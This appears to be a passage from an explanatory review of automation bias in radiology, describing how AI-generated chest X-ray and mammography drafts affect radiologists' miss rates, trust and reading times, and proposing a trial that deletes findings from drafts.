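In Hong's reader study, radiologists missed 15.7% of widened mediastinum cases without drafts and 9.2% with them. If the drafts omitted the finding in 10% of these cases, the result would fit radiologists who had no automation bias, missing 15.7% of the omitted cases and 8.5% of the others. It would fit equally well if they missed half of the omitted cases and 4.7% of the others. In the second scenario, drafts help patients on average but make a missed finding much more likely for patients whose finding the draft left out.

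Wrong AI suggestions can greatly reduce radiologists' accuracy. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with ratings suggested by an AI system, 12 of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The paper also cites evidence that wrong prompts from older detection software made readers miss cancers they had found without help, which is closer to the problem of omissions in generated drafts.

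Advice from people carries this risk too. In another experiment in that summary, Gaube and colleagues gave readers advice that people had written, some of it labelled as coming from an AI system. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whichever label it had. A radiologist who edits a trainee's draft presumably faces some of the same risk.

These experiments used explicit suggestions, and a mammogram rating is a single number that a reader can adopt without much thought. A chest X-ray report contains many statements, so a missing one could have a smaller or larger effect.

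Studies of chest X-ray drafts give only indirect evidence of how drafts influence radiologists' conclusions. In the Chinese trial, radiologists with drafts diagnosed pneumonia in 52.4% of patients, about 48 more than the 36.1% diagnosed by radiologists who read the same patients' X-rays without drafts. Bai and colleagues think the drafts gave junior radiologists the confidence to turn a "possible" finding into a definite one. The drafts evidently affected the diagnoses, but without CT or follow-up, nobody can tell how many of the extra ones were right.

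In Singapore, radiologists removed at least one suggested finding in 46.7% of cases and added a missing one in 3.1%. Sridharan and colleagues take this as a sign that the readers stayed vigilant. The removals do show that readers rejected false findings, though the software required them to consider each suggestion one by one. The low rate of additions could mean either that the tool missed very little or that readers seldom looked for what it had missed. The same radiologists had already reported on these X-rays without help, so the team could test directly for automation bias by checking how many findings from the first session disappeared in the second. The paper doesn't include this comparison.

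Radiologists may also come to trust the drafts more with use. In a second study by Hong's team, reading time fell by about a quarter with drafts from KARA-CXR on 756 X-rays, according to Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025). Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* adds that the share of drafts accepted without changes rose considerably over time, which the team attributes to growing confidence. If the drafts didn't improve, the radiologists either became less fussy about harmless differences or checked less carefully.

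There is some evidence that readers also reject AI output when it is correct. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), trainees and medical students read 35 chest X-rays, and the AI model alone did better than the readers who had its help, so they must have overruled it in cases where it was right. Experienced radiologists might do this more often or less often.

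Drafts also tend to omit findings where a reader needs the most help. At Northwestern, Huang and colleagues used the draft text to flag unexpected pneumothoraces that needed urgent attention. Radiologists reported 33 of these in 97,651 X-rays, and the system flagged 24 of them. In eight of the nine it missed, the radiologist had described the pneumothorax as small, suspected or uncertain, while the draft ruled out a significant one. The radiologists reported all nine, but most probably worked without drafts, since only a limited group had access. Sometimes the draft identified a pneumothorax first. One patient with a large pneumothorax went home from the emergency department after a preliminary reading missed it, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later.

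Drafts tend to omit the harder findings, which radiologists would miss more often than average even without automation bias. A fair test therefore has to compare the same findings with and without a draft that omits them. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) describes a pilot that comes close. It used simulated drafts to control the number of errors in each, and readers worked both from these drafts and from the standard template for a normal exam. The template also omits every abnormality, but radiologists know that nothing in it comes from the patient's image. The drafts highlighted all text about abnormal findings, which may help readers catch a false finding but draws their attention away from a missing one.

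Researchers could run a similar trial on chest X-rays by deleting one confirmed finding from each of a set of otherwise accurate drafts. Distinguishing a miss rate of 16% without drafts from 25% with them would take roughly 300 readings in each condition, or ten radiologists each reading 30 X-rays with drafts and 30 without, and somewhat more if the radiologists varied a lot. That is about the size of the Chinese trial and much smaller than the other three studies that measured reading time.
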